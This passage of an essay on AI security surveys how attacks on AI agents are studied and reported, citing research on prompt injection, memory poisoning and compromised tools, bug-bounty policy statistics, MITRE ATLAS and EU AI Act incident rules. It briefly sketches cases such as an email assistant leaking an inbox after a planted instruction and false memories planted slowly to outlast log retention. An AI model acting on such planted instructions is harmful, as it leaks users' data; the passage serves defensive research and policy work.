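Pustozerova and colleagues, 25 experts from universities, firms such as Microsoft, IBM and Qualcomm, and other organisations, studied the security of agents. They say that attackers increasingly target agents with prompt injection, false information planted in an agent's memory, and compromised tools. But they also say that relatively few attacks on AI in use have been documented, and that criminals overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and tampering with software that others rely on. Attacks calculated against a particular model have not yet appeared on a large scale.

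The last two claims need some caution, because the paper supports them with work from 2023 and 2024, including the studies by Apruzzese and Grosse, and agents have become much more common since then. The product flaws are newer evidence, but a catalogue entry shows that an attack was possible, not that a criminal carried it out. Prompt injection is probably the most important new attack, though the available data cannot show how often it succeeds outside tests.

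*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) points out that many attacks also go unreported or are discovered only after a system has been in use for some time. A firm may not report an attack because doing so could lose it customers, or because it never noticed the attack. In 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". These low counts suggest that such attacks were rare, but victims may also have failed to recognise them or described them in other words.

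### Ways to close the gap

The simplest proposal is to bring academics and practitioners together, as the US National Academies' workshop on securing AI systems tried to do. Such meetings cost little, but their effects are hard to trace, since a researcher who changes topic afterwards may have had other reasons. Industry tracks at conferences could have a more direct effect by reserving space for lessons from real systems. A security team could publish an account of how criminals got past its detector, even without a new algorithm. No study appears to have tested whether these tracks change what academics work on.

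Governments have already funded open tools, as DARPA did through GARD. The funding produced software that people use, but it did not guarantee that the software would be maintained. Researchers also have to learn from firms which attacks are common, because a toolkit does not contain that information.

Apruzzese and colleagues suggest that firms publish outlines of their systems, as Facebook did for the paper, and pay outsiders who report flaws. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI companies handle such reports. They found that 36% had no official way to receive them, and only 18% mentioned AI security in their policies. Companies were much more willing to accept some reports than others:

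| Type of problem | Share of policies that accept reports |
|---|---|
| Model extraction | 90% |
| Adversarial examples | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |

Companies are most willing to hear about problems that resemble ordinary security flaws or threaten their own property. Jailbreaks are harder to fix and may affect other people more than the company. Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents up to December 2024. Most of the incidents involved harmful or misleading content, whereas companies and academics concentrated on technical flaws. However, the incident database relies on public reports, and a stolen model is less likely to make the news than an offensive chatbot, so the difference does not prove that academics chose the wrong problems.

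Shared incident data would best show which attacks matter. Kumar and colleagues proposed a catalogue of attacks on machine learning in 2020, and MITRE, the non-profit that contributed to GARD, now runs one called ATLAS. ATLAS gives researchers and security staff a common vocabulary, but it doesn't show how often attackers have used each technique.

Ordinary cybersecurity has better incident counts than AI security. The telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly report that pools anonymous data from its own investigators, police, insurers and others. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the 2026 edition analysed more than 31,000 incidents in 145 countries. Anonymity gives victims less reason to hide an attack, and pooling lets readers see patterns that no single firm could. A similar report on AI could show, for example, whether hidden instructions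 or stolen passwords cause more AI assistants to leak data.

Reports of attacks on AI agents would need more detail than most existing reports. If an email assistant leaks an inbox, investigators need to know which message contained the instruction that caused the leak, what the assistant stored in its memory and which tools it used. Pustozerova and colleagues say no standard for reporting attacks on agents exists yet. They also warn that detailed reports could expose private data, and that criminals could attack the reporting system.

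European law will require some reporting, but it may not fill the gap soon. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents from August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main rules for those systems until December 2027 or August 2028. The law also requires firms to keep activity logs for at least six months. An attacker who plants false information in an agent's memory a little at a time could take longer than that, and the firm might have deleted the evidence before anyone noticed.
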